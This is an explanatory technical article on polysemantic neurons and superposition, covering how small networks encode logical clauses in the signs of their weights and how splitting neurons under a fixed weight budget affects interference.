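# Splitting Neurons into Sparser Units to Reduce Polysemanticity in Code Models

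## What a polysemantic neuron is, and what "code" means here

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes on the result. In many networks, the neuron first applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons that work side by side form a layer, and the numbers they pass on are the layer's activations. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's answers are good.

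A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this picture contains a cat" or "this logical condition is true". A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones, which makes the network hard to interpret and may also make it less accurate. One remedy is to split the neuron into several parts with fewer connections each, in the hope of separating the features. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) did this with small networks that learn logical formulas, without increasing the number of non-zero weights. Whether this can work depends a good deal on how the neuron became polysemantic.

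### One neuron, several features

AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI safety, describes a neuron in a vision network that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. As far as anyone can tell, the cats and the cars have nothing in common except that they activate this neuron. If it detected sleekness, for example, it should also fire for snakes and ferrets, but when researchers generated many images that strongly activate neurons like this one, they found only cats and cars.

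Neurons in language models can respond to wider mixtures of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a single neuron that responds to city names, date formats, proper names and programming-language tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word).

The definition depends on the word "unrelated". *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea back to Nguyen and colleagues, who in 2016 described "multifaceted" neurons that fire for many types of feature. It reserves the term "polysemantic" for neurons whose features are unrelated. Deciding whether features are unrelated takes judgement, and that judgement can be wrong. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron in a language model may seem to respond to several concepts because the inputs that activate it all contain the same word in different senses. For example,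 a neuron that fires for "class" in both a Python program and a story about a school may have two unrelated features, or may just be responding to the word.

Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. AISafety.info gives the example of two neurons with five features each, joined by one weight. That weight covers 25 possible connections between features, and its value doesn't show which of them the network uses.

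### Superposition and interference

The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is that a layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) started from an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Such a layer can represent only as many features as it has neurons. They then trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data to study when superposition occurs, meaning that a network represents more features than it has dimensions (a layer has one dimension per neuron). Each feature has its own pattern of activity across the neurons, called its direction. Because there are more directions than neurons, the directions must overlap, so some neurons must respond to more than one feature.

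Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, work through the smallest case. Take two features, f₁ and f₂. Each has the value 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0, independently of the other. The layer has room for a single number, h, and stores

h = f₁ − f₂.

The first feature is read as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only the first is present, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only the second is present, h is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. If neither is present, both readings are correctly 0. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and both readings are again 0. This happens with probability p², which is one input in ten thousand for features that each occur once in a hundred. A layer that represented only f₁ would be wrong about f₂ once in a hundred inputs.

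So the trade-off is good when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. It also depends on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of h recovers half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

The error in this example is interference, the error that arises when features share neurons or weights. In general, let wᵢ be the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. The layer's activation is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature, and a reading along wᵢ gives

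fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ.

The first term is the feature itself and the rest is interference. The interference vanishes when the directions are at right angles to one another, but a layer of m neurons has room for only m such directions. For n features with n greater than m, the squares of the overlaps wᵢ · wⱼ, summed over every ordered pair of different features, come to at least n(n − m)/m. For three features in two neurons, this minimum is 1.5. Three directions at 120 degrees reach it, since each of the six ordered pairs has an overlap of −1/2. If one feature is present, ReLU removes the negative readings of the other two and nothing is lost. If two are present at equal strength, each reads at half its true value, by the same formula. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the layer is in the same state as when no feature is present. No choice of directions can get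 below the bound, and lowering it takes fewer features or more neurons, which is the basic case for splitting.

Interference does not always reduce accuracy, because the ReLU can remove much of it and rare features seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* presents interference as a downside that comes with compression, while *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall, 2024) finds that polysemantic neurons have advantages for learning. Kong and colleagues hold that interference degrades performance, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

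### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about what a neuron responds to, and superposition is one of several explanations for it.

The simplest alternative is a matter of alignment. Shi and colleagues begin with two features in two neurons, one feature to each, and rotate the directions by 45 degrees. The activations become, for example,

a = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and b = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

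Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. The feature directions are still at right angles, so (a + b)/√2 returns f₁ exactly and (b − a)/√2 returns f₂, with no interference. The neurons are polysemantic because the feature directions don't align with individual neurons, not because there are too few neurons. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* makes the same point about layers with as many neurons as features.

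Training can also assign several features to one neuron by accident. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), and their earlier LessWrong post, *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023), describes the mechanism in detail. The network in the post is trained to reproduce inputs that each contain exactly one of n features, using a layer of m neurons, where m is at least n. A penalty during training pushes activations towards zero.

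The weights start out random, so for each feature some neuron happens to have the largest weight. Training strengthens weights in proportion to their size, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until one neuron represents the whole feature. Two features may have their largest weight in the same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere with each other, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output keeps the features apart, as in the example of f₁ − f₂. Sharing the neuron then does not increase the loss, so training does not undo it.

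With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. A given pair has its largest weights in the same neuron with probability 1/m, and those weights have opposite signs half of the time, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m). Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons roughly matched this estimate. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons for 256 neurons and 4 for 4,096, even though the larger network has sixteen neurons for every feature.

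By the usual definition this is not superposition, because neurons outnumber features. Shi and colleagues use a broader definition, which requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover the features. A pair of features with opposite signs in one neuron would meet both conditions. The two definitions are useful for different questions, and whether a layer is too narrow depends on the number of features.

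The post leaves open whether most polysemanticity in large trained networks is incidental or necessary, and it gives no figure for how common the incidental kind is there. A reader objected in the comments that the result probably depends on never showing the network two features at once, and predicted that the polysemantic neurons would mostly disappear if features often appeared together. The reply was that unrelated features seldom appear together in practice either, though it conceded that this needs testing. The 2024 paper adds that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty, but it gives no figure for large networks either.

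### Why the cause matters for a split

If superposition causes the polysemanticity, the layer has too few neurons for its features, and splitting adds more. The lower bound on overlap falls as the number of neurons, m, rises, and it reaches zero when there is a neuron for every feature.

Splitting is the wrong tool if the features are only at an angle to the neurons. Splitting the neuron a above by feature gives one part that holds f₁/√2 and another that holds −f₂/√2. Both parts are monosemantic, but the rest of each feature is still in b. Splitting b the same way leaves four neurons carrying what two carried before, whereas a rotation would separate the features without adding neurons.

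Incidental polysemanticity is harder to fix. Widening the layer helps, but slowly. For the expected number of polysemantic neurons to fall below one, the 256 features in the experiment would need more than 16,000 neurons (calculated from n²/4m). The post suggests copying the polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that later layers receive the same total, adding a little noise to the incoming weights, and training for a few more steps. The copies may then diverge until each represents one feature. The post reports no trial of this idea, but it closely resembles the method of Kong and colleagues, who also copy a neuron partway through training but give each copy a different share of the incoming weights.

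We cannot tell from the neuron's responses which case applies. Shi and colleagues say they have not resolved the source of the mixing, and the LessWrong post raises the question of whether the final state of a network is enough to tell or whether one also needs its training history. So a split that raises accuracy does not by itself prove that the network was in superposition, because the mixing it undid may have been accidental.

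### Clauses, and two kinds of "code model"

Nobody has a list of the true features in a vision network, so researchers had to search for features such as snakes and ferrets. In a logical formula the features are known, because whoever writes the formula chooses them.

A literal is a Boolean variable, one that is either true or false, or the negation of such a variable. A clause is an AND of literals, true only if all of them are. A formula in disjunctive normal form, or DNF, is an OR of clauses, true if at least one clause is. With ∧ for AND and ∨ for OR, a DNF formula with two clauses is

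(x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₅ ∧ x₆ ∧ x₇ ∧ x₈).

Kong and colleagues use formulas of this form, usually with more clauses. Every clause has four literals, there are no negations, and each variable appears once in the whole formula. The network receives the truth values of the variables and must output whether the formula is true. Each clause counts as one feature, and the features are unrelated by construction because no two clauses share a variable. This is convenient because, as *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) by Scherlis and colleagues explains, one can confidently call a neuron polysemantic when it combines input features that are independent and do not interact in the process that generates the data.

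Interference also occurs here if a neuron has the same positive weight on all eight variables, so that it in effect counts how many are true. When only x₁ to x₄ are true, the count is 4 and the formula is true. When only x₁, x₂, x₅ and x₆ are true, the count is again 4, but the formula is false because neither clause is complete. The neuron therefore gives the same output for both inputs. Two neurons, one connected to x₁ to x₄ and the other to x₅ to x₈, can distinguish these inputs with the same total of eight incoming weights.

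In the first version of their paper, from October 2025, Kong and colleagues called tasks like this one "Boolean code problems". "Code" in this literature has roughly its sense in coding theory, a scheme for representing information. Shi and colleagues use it for the assignment of features to directions, and Kong and colleagues for the pattern of weight signs by which a neuron represents a clause. Neither use involves a programming language. But "code model" usually means a language model trained on source code, such as Python, so "program-code model" is a safer name for that kind of model.

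This difference matters because most of the evidence on splitting neurons along clauses comes from the first kind of network, often with only eight neurons in its hidden layer, the layer between input and output. Kong and colleagues also split neurons in image classifiers, where they had to guess at groups of features. They leave transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to future work. A language model that reads Python programs does not come with a formula whose clauses could be used to divide its neurons, even though the programs are full of Boolean conditions.

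Methods also differ in what they divide and when. Fixed parameter expansion, the method of Kong and colleagues, divides a neuron's incoming weights among several new neurons partway through training. Other methods divide a neuron's weights after training. Sparse autoencoders leave the neurons unchanged and divide a layer's activations into a sum of a few learned features.

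## How a small network stores logical clauses in its weights

The networks that Kong and colleagues split are small enough to work through by hand. A hidden layer of ReLU neurons receives the variables of a formula. One output neuron multiplies each activation by an outgoing weight, then adds up the products and a bias. It converts this total into a probability that the formula is true, and a total above zero counts as "true".

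### The formulas and the examples

In the paper's main example, the formula has eight clauses of four literals, and each of its 32 variables appears once. Half of the training examples make the formula true. To produce each of these, the generator picks a clause, sets its four variables to true, and then sets other variables to true at random until 8 to 12 are true.

The generator makes half of the false examples by drawing random inputs and discarding any that satisfy a clause. The other half are near misses, for which it starts as it would for a true example and then switches off one of the four variables in the chosen clause. A network cannot do well just by counting true variables, because a near miss may have only one fewer than a true example.

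The network receives each variable's truth value as a random real number, between 3 and 3.5 for true and between 0 and 0.5 for false. Kong and colleagues added this variation to make training more stable and help the network generalise.

### The soft AND, and how a second clause breaks it

If a neuron has a weight of 1 on each variable of one clause and 0 on all the others, its weighted sum is at least 4 × 3 = 12 when the clause is satisfied and at most 3 × 3.5 + 0.5 = 11 in a near miss. (The sums in this part are calculated from the ranges above and are not findings of the paper.) With a bias of −11.5, the neuron outputs at least 0.5 for a satisfied clause and exactly 0 for a near miss. Kong and colleagues call this a soft AND because it works on numbers that are only roughly true or false.

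Eight such neurons, one per clause, can solve the task with 32 non-zero incoming weights between them. Each has an outgoing weight of 1, and the output neuron has a bias of −0.25. The output neuron's total is then at least 0.25 if any clause is satisfied and −0.25 otherwise. If a trained network of this size fails, it is because training did not find this solution.

Now give the neuron a weight of 1 on the four variables of another clause as well. Its weighted sums change as follows.

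| True variables in the two clauses | Sum with one clause's weights | Sum with both clauses' weights |
|---|---|---|
| All four of the original clause, none of the other | 12 to 14 | 12 to 16 |
| Three of the original clause, none of the other | 9 to 11 | 9 to 13 |
| Two of each clause | 6 to 8 | 12 to 16 |

Like the counting neuron described earlier, this one misfires on two true literals from each clause. No bias can prevent this, because any bias that keeps the neuron off for the false input also keeps it off for the true one. The near miss can now cause a misfire too, because its sum can reach 13 and, if the random values are evenly spread, exceeds 11.5 about 11% of the time.

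Such inputs are common. If 10 of the 32 variables are true at random, a given pair of clauses contains four or more true literals about 19% of the time, but one of the two clauses is complete only about 1% of the time. Most of the neuron's activations are therefore interference. A network that uses neurons like this one needs other neurons to correct them.

### Reading codes from the signs of weights

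In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) propose that trained networks store logical clauses by giving each one a code spread across several neurons, a scheme they call feature channel coding. All three also worked on the splitting paper, which takes its notion of a code from this work.

Their simplest example is a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons, trained on a formula with eight clauses of two literals each. They arrange its weights in a grid with one row per neuron and one column per variable, place the two columns of each clause side by side, and keep only the neurons with a positive outgoing weight. In every remaining row, the two variables of a clause have almost identical weights. The neurons in which both weights are positive make up the clause's code. These neurons also have a negative bias, so each computes a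 soft AND.

The clause x₃ ∧ x₁₁ is coded by neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, while x₉ ∧ x₁₃ is coded by neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. Neuron 4 is polysemantic because it belongs to the codes of four clauses, including x₀ ∧ x₄. It therefore responds about as strongly to x₃ and x₄, which don't form a clause, as to x₃ and x₁₁. But x₃ and x₄ both have positive weights in only two neurons of this group, compared with six for x₃ and x₁₁, and the output neuron adds up the whole group. A false response in one neuron therefore affects the output less when the code contains more neurons.

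Neurons with a negative outgoing weight supply evidence that the formula is false. Neuron 3 has positive weights on both x₃ and x₄, so it fires when both are true and lowers the total. Its weights on x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs and largely cancel. Adler and colleagues give an example for clauses of four literals, a neuron with weights −1, −1, −1 and +2 and a bias of +1. With inputs of 0 and 1, this neuron is silent when all four variables are true and fires if one of the three with negative weights is false. It stays silent if only the variable with the positive weight is false, so it detects three of the four cases in which exactly one variable is false.

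The network had 16 neurons for eight clauses, so it could have used a separate neuron for each clause, but training produced overlapping codes. Adler and colleagues suspect that solutions with overlap far outnumber those without, which makes gradient descent more likely to reach one with overlap. They offer no proof, but the observation is consistent with the incidental polysemanticity that Lecomte and colleagues describe.

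For two-literal clauses, the formula can be recovered from the incoming weights alone by taking the absolute value of each weight and pairing each column with the one it correlates with most. Over ten random formulas for each network size and amount of training data, this method was almost always right when the network had learned the formula well. In the four-literal experiments, Adler and colleagues instead start with the known clauses and count how often the expected signs occur.

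### How codes appear during training

A network of 32 neurons trained on four clauses of four literals shows how codes form. Neurons with four positive weights on a clause became more common during the first pass through the training data, and their number stopped rising after the second. At that point the training error was still around 55%, worse than the 50% that guessing would give on balanced data. The error disappeared only later, when many of the neurons with negative outgoing weights changed from two positive and two negative weights per clause to one positive and three negative.

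Kong and colleagues cite this work for a tight correlation between codes and performance. That is a fair description of the final networks, but in this training run the codes formed well before the network became accurate. Four positive weights and a suitable bias are evidently not enough to make the network accurate, and a split that only made these codes cleaner would not change the other half of the mechanism.

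### How many codes fit

Adler and colleagues then increased the number of clauses until the networks failed. They used 32 inputs, hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and between 2 and 64 clauses of four literals, with ten random formulas for each combination. Each network trained on 20,000 examples, and every false example was a near miss. Formulas with more than eight clauses had to reuse variables, because eight clauses of four literals already use all 32. At 64 clauses, each variable appears in eight clauses on average.

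A neuron codes for a clause if it has positive weights on all four of the clause's literals and a positive outgoing weight. With 64 neurons and four clauses, each clause had about 14 coding neurons, and this number fell as clauses were added. In all three sizes of network, errors began to accumulate roughly when the number of clauses reached the number of neurons and the average number of coding neurons per clause dropped below a threshold between 1.5 and 2.

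They explain this with a count of the available weights. Let j be the number of hidden neurons, ℓ the number of inputs and k the number of clauses. About half of the neurons have a positive outgoing weight, and about half of the incoming weights of each are positive, which gives jℓ/4 usable weights. A coding neuron needs four of them for each clause it encodes, so the average number per clause is at most about

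jℓ/(16k).

For 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses, this gives 2, almost exactly the value the trained networks reached. The negative half of the weights is needed to prevent the misfire described above.

The formula is an estimate, not a strict limit, because it ignores overlap between clauses. With 64 clauses and 32 neurons, it predicts one coding neuron per clause, and the networks had slightly more. But if the signs were random, each of the 16 neurons with positive outgoing weights would match a given clause with probability 1/16, which also gives an average of one. The match is therefore weaker evidence for the formula than it seems. Better evidence comes from a separate series with 64 clauses, in which coding neurons were about 1.7 to 2 times as common as in random weights.

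The formula also implies that splitting makes no room for additional coding neurons, because the product jℓ is the number of incoming weights, and fixed parameter expansion leaves that number unchanged. Splitting can still reduce the need for negative weights, because a neuron connected to a single clause does not have to distinguish it from others. Kong and colleagues expect splitting to help by providing more neurons to hold the codes, which reduces the overlap between them. However, Adler and colleagues measured the overlap in their networks and saw no indication that it was what stopped the networks from learning. The splitting experiments are therefore needed to determine whether overlap reduces accuracy.

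The formula and the results also disagree in the case that matters most here, a network with eight neurons, 32 inputs and eight clauses. The formula gives two coding neurons per clause, which is about enough, but Kong and colleagues found clear codes for only four of the eight clauses in their unsplit network of this size. The two papers use different training examples, which may explain some of the gap, but training may not find a code even when the network has room for one.

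### Negation, shared variables and other formulas

The account also fits well when clauses contain a negated variable. Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden neurons on two clauses, each with three plain variables and one negated one. The coding neurons had positive weights on the three plain variables and a negative weight on the negated one. The output was 0.9999 when the three plain variables of one clause were true and the negated one was false, and it fell to 0.0015 when the negated variable was also true. In a larger series of formulas, this pattern became rarer as clauses were added, much as the four-positive pattern had.

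To test shared variables more directly, they trained one hidden layer of 32 neurons to evaluate several formulas at once. Each formula had eight clauses and used every variable once, but the formulas grouped the variables differently.

| Formulas | Clauses in total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | both answers correct on 97.30% of test inputs |
| 3 | 24 | all three correct on 95.05% |
| 4 | 32 | error of around one third |

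The network largely divided its neurons among the formulas. A neuron with a large positive weight to one output encoded clauses from that formula and few from the others. This scheme failed at 32 clauses for 32 neurons, but Adler and colleagues call their attempts at this size initial, so better training might have helped.

When trained on a formula in conjunctive normal form, which is an AND of ORs, the network learned an equivalent formula. Its hidden neurons detected pairs of variables that were both false, and their negative outgoing weights made the network reject any input containing such a pair. The researchers had expected the hidden neurons to compute the ORs. Reading the codes therefore gives a formula with the same truth table as the one that generated the data, but different clauses. This matters for any attempt to split neurons by a task's features, because the features a network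 uses may differ from those in the problem statement.

The codes also don't capture the full computation. In another experiment, a network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons had to detect four consecutive ones, which it did with about 99% test accuracy. Each possible position had an average of 12.77 coding neurons. Adler and colleagues then discarded the output layer and used these neurons alone to find the positions, identifying the exact set in 82.63% of cases. When the task was only to detect whether any run of four ones was present, this method missed 7.66% of the true cases, while the network missed 1.65%. The difference is presumably due partly to the neurons with negative outgoing weights, which the method ignores.

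These networks have only one hidden layer, and the variables of the formulas are known. If a preceding layer mixes the variables, the signs of the weights look random until the mixing is undone, which Adler and colleagues did by multiplying the weights by the known mixing matrix. Most of their counts of coding neurons come from networks with such a mixing layer, and training without it gave similar results. For deeper networks they outline a layer-by-layer procedure, but say they cannot yet carry out its central step. Their work does not show that language models or image classifiers use such codes.

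### Limits on computing many ANDs at once

The count of available weights applies to one arrangement that training finds. Theoretical work has studied the minimum number of neurons needed under any arrangement, usually for networks that must output many ANDs separately instead of combining them into one answer.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers how a network can compute the AND of every pair of m Boolean inputs. The obvious solution uses one neuron for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals x₁ ∧ x₂ for inputs of 0 and 1. The paper's construction uses far fewer neurons. It connects each neuron to a small random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that the neuron fires if at least two inputs in its subset are true. To read off the AND of a pair, it averages the activations of all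 neurons connected to both inputs.

Every neuron in this construction is used for many pairs, and it misfires just as the neuron with two clauses did. The average is still accurate if the inputs are sparse, because the misfires for any one pair then affect only a small share of its neurons. If at most a fixed number of inputs are true, the width required for an error of ε grows only as log⁸ m / ε². When the inputs are in superposition, the width grows as √m / ε², up to logarithmic factors.

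These results describe very large m, and at realistic sizes the logarithmic factors are large. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸ m, with logarithms to base 2, is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million inputs. A million inputs have about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so the obvious solution of one neuron per pair would need that many neurons. For an error of 0.1, and with the unknown constant set to 1, the construction would need about 2.5 × 10¹², or five times as many (calculated from the formula, not a published result).

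Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on how many features a network of a given size can compute. If one architecture can perform many different tasks depending only on its parameters, the parameters must contain enough information to specify the task. Specifying m′ pairwise ANDs takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer of n neurons that reads from n others has n² weights, so with a constant number of bits per weight it can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The bound also holds for networks that make some errors. A layer can represent far more features than it can compute, since n neurons can hold a number of sparse features that is exponential in n.

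Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to their bound, with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons. They assume that the layer's inputs and outputs are both in superposition and that only a constant number of inputs are true. The first construction of Hänni and colleagues can use fewer neurons because it receives its inputs separately rather than in superposition, so the bound does not apply to it.

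None of this applies directly to the splitting experiments, because their inputs also arrive separately, a quarter or more of the variables are true in a typical example, and the network gives only one answer. But in the theory, the number of parameters is the basic limit on what a network can compute, whereas Kong and colleagues present the number of neurons as a separate way to improve the network. These views can both be true if small trained networks compute much less than their parameters allow, as the hand-built solution with eight neurons suggests.

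Training does not necessarily lead to sparse constructions like these. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained networks to compute every pairwise AND of 100 inputs, usually with 1,000 hidden neurons and three inputs true at a time. The resulting networks were fully dense, with every neuron contributing to every output. Each neuron's incoming weights took just two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, apparently assigned at random.

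The network can compute the AND of two inputs from the average activations of four groups of neurons, sorted by their weights on those inputs. Let A be the average for neurons with the positive weight on both inputs, C the average for those with the negative weight on both, and B₁ and B₂ the averages for the two mixed groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other true inputs, 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) is 1 if both inputs are true and 0 otherwise. Other true inputs add noise, but averaging over many neurons reduces it. From about ten true inputs, the networks began to use other methods instead of this circuit. Some just added the two inputs, while others left their incoming weights at the random starting values and relied on the output weights.

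Newgas reports that the networks did not form separate, sparse circuits even with 4,950 hidden neurons, one for each pair. The experiment penalized large weights and used much sparser inputs than the Boolean task of Kong and colleagues, so the tendency toward dense weights may not carry over to that task. But the result suggests that adding neurons will not by itself make training divide the clauses among them, and that the sparse connections may have to be imposed.

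## Splitting each neuron while keeping the number of weights fixed

Fixed parameter expansion (FPE) imposes sparse connections on a trained dense network. Kong and colleagues replace each hidden neuron with α sub-neurons, where the expansion factor α is 2 or 4 in most of their experiments. They present FPE as an experimental way to vary the number of neurons without adding weights, not as a method ready for deployment.

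### The procedure

The starting point is a dense network with d inputs, h hidden neurons and C outputs.

1. Train the dense network until it is close to its final accuracy.
2. Copy every hidden neuron α times.
3. Divide the d inputs into α groups of roughly equal size and assign one group to each copy. A mask, which is a row of ones and zeros, sets the copy's other incoming weights to zero. The masks are disjoint, so each input goes to exactly one copy.
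4. Give every copy the original bias.
5. Give every copy the original outgoing weights at full strength.
6. Remove the weights with the smallest absolute values, from both layers, until the number of non-zero weights is back to where it started.
7. Continue training with the masks fixed, so that the removed weights stay at zero.

The first phase usually lasts 25 epochs, or passes through the training data. Kong and colleagues chose this number so that the dense network would reach at least 95% of the performance of a fully trained one. The split network then trains for another 25 epochs. The dense baseline also trains for 50 epochs, so extra training cannot explain an advantage for the split network. For the eight-neuron network whose weight codes they display, they instead used 1,000 epochs of pre-training and fine-tuning to make the codes easier to see.

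This schedule is probably not the best one for FPE. In the first version of the paper, Kong and colleagues varied the time of the split on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and found that earlier splits led to higher final accuracy. They suggest that a late split may trap the network in the representations it learned while dense. They also found that a variant of step 7, which periodically restores some removed weights at random and prunes an equal number of the smallest ones, did better than fixed masks.

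### Three ways to divide the inputs

When the formula is known, a clause-aligned split can set the masks so that all four variables of a clause go to the same sub-neuron. With eight clauses and α = 2, each sub-neuron receives four clauses. This halves the number of clauses that can interfere within a neuron, but the split alone does not make any neuron monosemantic. Any further separation has to come from training the resulting 16 neurons.

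A random split doesn't depend on the clauses, so it will often divide a clause between sub-neurons. But a clause that one neuron's masks divide may stay whole under another neuron's masks.

The third method looks for groups of inputs in the trained weights. It uses the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between the weight vectors of the inputs. If wₙᵢ is the weight from input i to neuron n, the entry for inputs i and j is

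Gᵢⱼ = Σₙ wₙᵢ wₙⱼ.

The entry is large when the two inputs have similar weights in most neurons, as the variables of a clause do in the networks Adler and colleagues studied. In an example with two clauses and two neurons, the first neuron has a weight of 1 on every variable, and the second has 1 on the variables of one clause and −1 on those of the other. Both neurons are polysemantic, but two variables from the same clause give an entry of 1 + 1 = 2, while two from different clauses give 1 − 1 = 0. The matrix therefore separates clauses that neither neuron separates on its own.

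For image data, Kong and colleagues cluster the rows of this matrix, treat each cluster as a clause, and spread the clusters evenly over the sub-neurons. They do not name the clustering algorithm used for the masks, though they use k-means in a separate analysis of Boolean networks. The method's obvious weakness is that it can only find groups that the dense network already treats alike. If interference has kept the network from learning a feature, that feature's inputs may not form a cluster, even though a good split would help such features most.

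### Counting the weights

The network in the main Boolean example has 32 inputs, eight hidden neurons and one output. The counts below are calculated from the procedure with α = 2.

| | Dense network | After copying and masking | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Incoming weights | 8 × 32 = 256 | 16 × 16 = 256 | 256 or slightly fewer |
| Outgoing weights | 8 | 16 | 16 or fewer |
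| Total weights | 264 | 272 | 264 |

The masks keep the first layer at 256 weights, but the output layer doubles, adding eight weights that must be removed. Kong and colleagues give two different formulas for this excess: (α − 1)C in the main text, which equals 1 here, and (α − 1)hC in the appendix pseudocode, which equals 8. The appendix formula matches the count, though the one in the main text would be correct as the excess per original neuron.

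The effect of pruning depends on which eight weights are the smallest. With a single output, each sub-neuron has only one outgoing weight, so removing it disconnects the sub-neuron, although the 16 incoming weights still count towards the budget. Sub-neurons of the same parent also start with identical outgoing weights, so if one is small enough to prune, the others are too.

Eight weights out of 272 is 3%, but the share that must be pruned grows quickly with the number of outputs. For many of their image experiments, Kong and colleagues use CLIP, a network from OpenAI, to turn each picture into a list of 512 numbers, and train their small network on these lists. With 512 inputs and 100 classes, pruning has to remove 14% of the weights at α = 2, 33% at α = 4 and 53% at α = 8, whatever the number of hidden neurons (calculated from the second formula). At the larger expansion factors, FPE therefore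 prunes heavily as well as splitting neurons, and a change in accuracy reflects both.

Deeper networks have the same problem between hidden layers, because each layer after an expanded one receives more inputs. Kong and colleagues therefore expand only every other hidden layer and leave the final classification layer alone. If two successive layers have h neurons each and the first also has h inputs, doubling the first layer's neurons leaves it with h² weights and gives the second 2h². Pruning must remove a third of these weights to restore the original total of 2h².

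### The split changes the function

The soft AND described earlier, with its bias of −11.5, outputs 0.5 when its clause is true and each variable has its minimum "true" value of 3. Suppose a random split sends two of the variables to each sub-neuron. Each now receives 6, adds the full bias of −11.5 and outputs 0. The parent detected the clause, but neither sub-neuron does. (These sums, like the ones below, are worked from the ranges in the training data and are not findings of the paper.)

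Further training can't repair the two sub-neurons in this case. Two variables can contribute at most 7, so no input activates either sub-neuron, and a ReLU neuron that is inactive on every example receives no gradient from the training error. Other neurons would have to learn the detector instead. In a real trained network the weights are less regular, and a sub-neuron with 16 inputs will usually still activate on some examples.

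Dividing the bias along with the inputs would not solve the problem. With a bias of −5.75, each half fires whenever its own two variables are true. A satisfied clause then gives a combined output between 0.5 and 2.5, and a clause with only three of its four variables true gives between 0.25 and 1.25. The ranges overlap, so the output no longer separates true clauses from false ones.

A random split can also make a neuron fire when it should be silent. For example, Adler and colleagues' neuron has inputs of 0 or 1, weights of −1, −1, −1 and +2, and a bias of +1. It is silent when all four variables of the clause are true. If a split puts the +2 together with one of the −1 weights and copies the bias, that sub-neuron outputs 2 on the same input. Because its outgoing weight is negative, it counts against the clause even though the clause is true.

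A clause-aligned split of the soft AND does no harm, because one sub-neuron receives the entire clause and behaves exactly like the parent. For a neuron with weights of 1 on two clauses, sending the clauses to different sub-neurons is an immediate improvement. The parent misfired when two variables of each clause were true. In that case, each sub-neuron receives only 6 to 8 and does not fire, but it still fires when its own clause is complete.

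This example also shows why FPE copies the outgoing weights without dividing them. When one clause is true, only one sub-neuron fires, and its output of 0.5 must be enough to keep the total above 0 after the output neuron's bias of −0.25 is added. Halving the outgoing weight would make the total exactly 0, which does not count as "true".

Even a good split usually needs retraining. The dense network may have learned to correct the parent neuron's misfires with other neurons, and once the split removes those misfires, the corrections become errors. Methods that split a trained neuron without changing the network's output avoid this problem, but FPE has to change the function to remove interference.

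### What the fixed budget leaves out

"Fixed parameters" refers to the number of non-zero weights, excluding biases. In the Boolean example, the split increases the hidden biases from 8 to 16, which raises the total of adjustable numbers from 273 to 281, or about 3%. Neither of the two formulas for the excess includes the biases. The difference becomes negligible when each neuron has hundreds of inputs.

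The network must also store its masks, which can be done with a label of log₂ α bits per weight because each input of an original neuron goes to exactly one of α sub-neurons. Kong and colleagues call this overhead negligible, and it adds about 3% to storage when α = 2 and weights are 32 bits. But many large networks now store weights in far fewer bits. With α = 4 and 4-bit weights, the labels would increase storage by half.

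The expanded layer also produces α times as many activations, which must be held in memory while the network runs. Kong and colleagues consider this extra memory modest compared with what the weights take up, but the comparison depends on how many examples the network processes at once, because each example adds its own activations and no new weights.

Kong and colleagues argue for fixing the number of non-zero weights because moving them from memory often limits the speed of modern accelerators. The largest hidden drawback of splitting is that it then relies on a sparse kernel, a low-level routine that stores and multiplies only the non-zero weights. An ordinary dense kernel would treat the split first layer of the Boolean example as a grid of 16 × 32 = 512 weights, half of them zero, so the layer would take twice the memory and arithmetic of the original.

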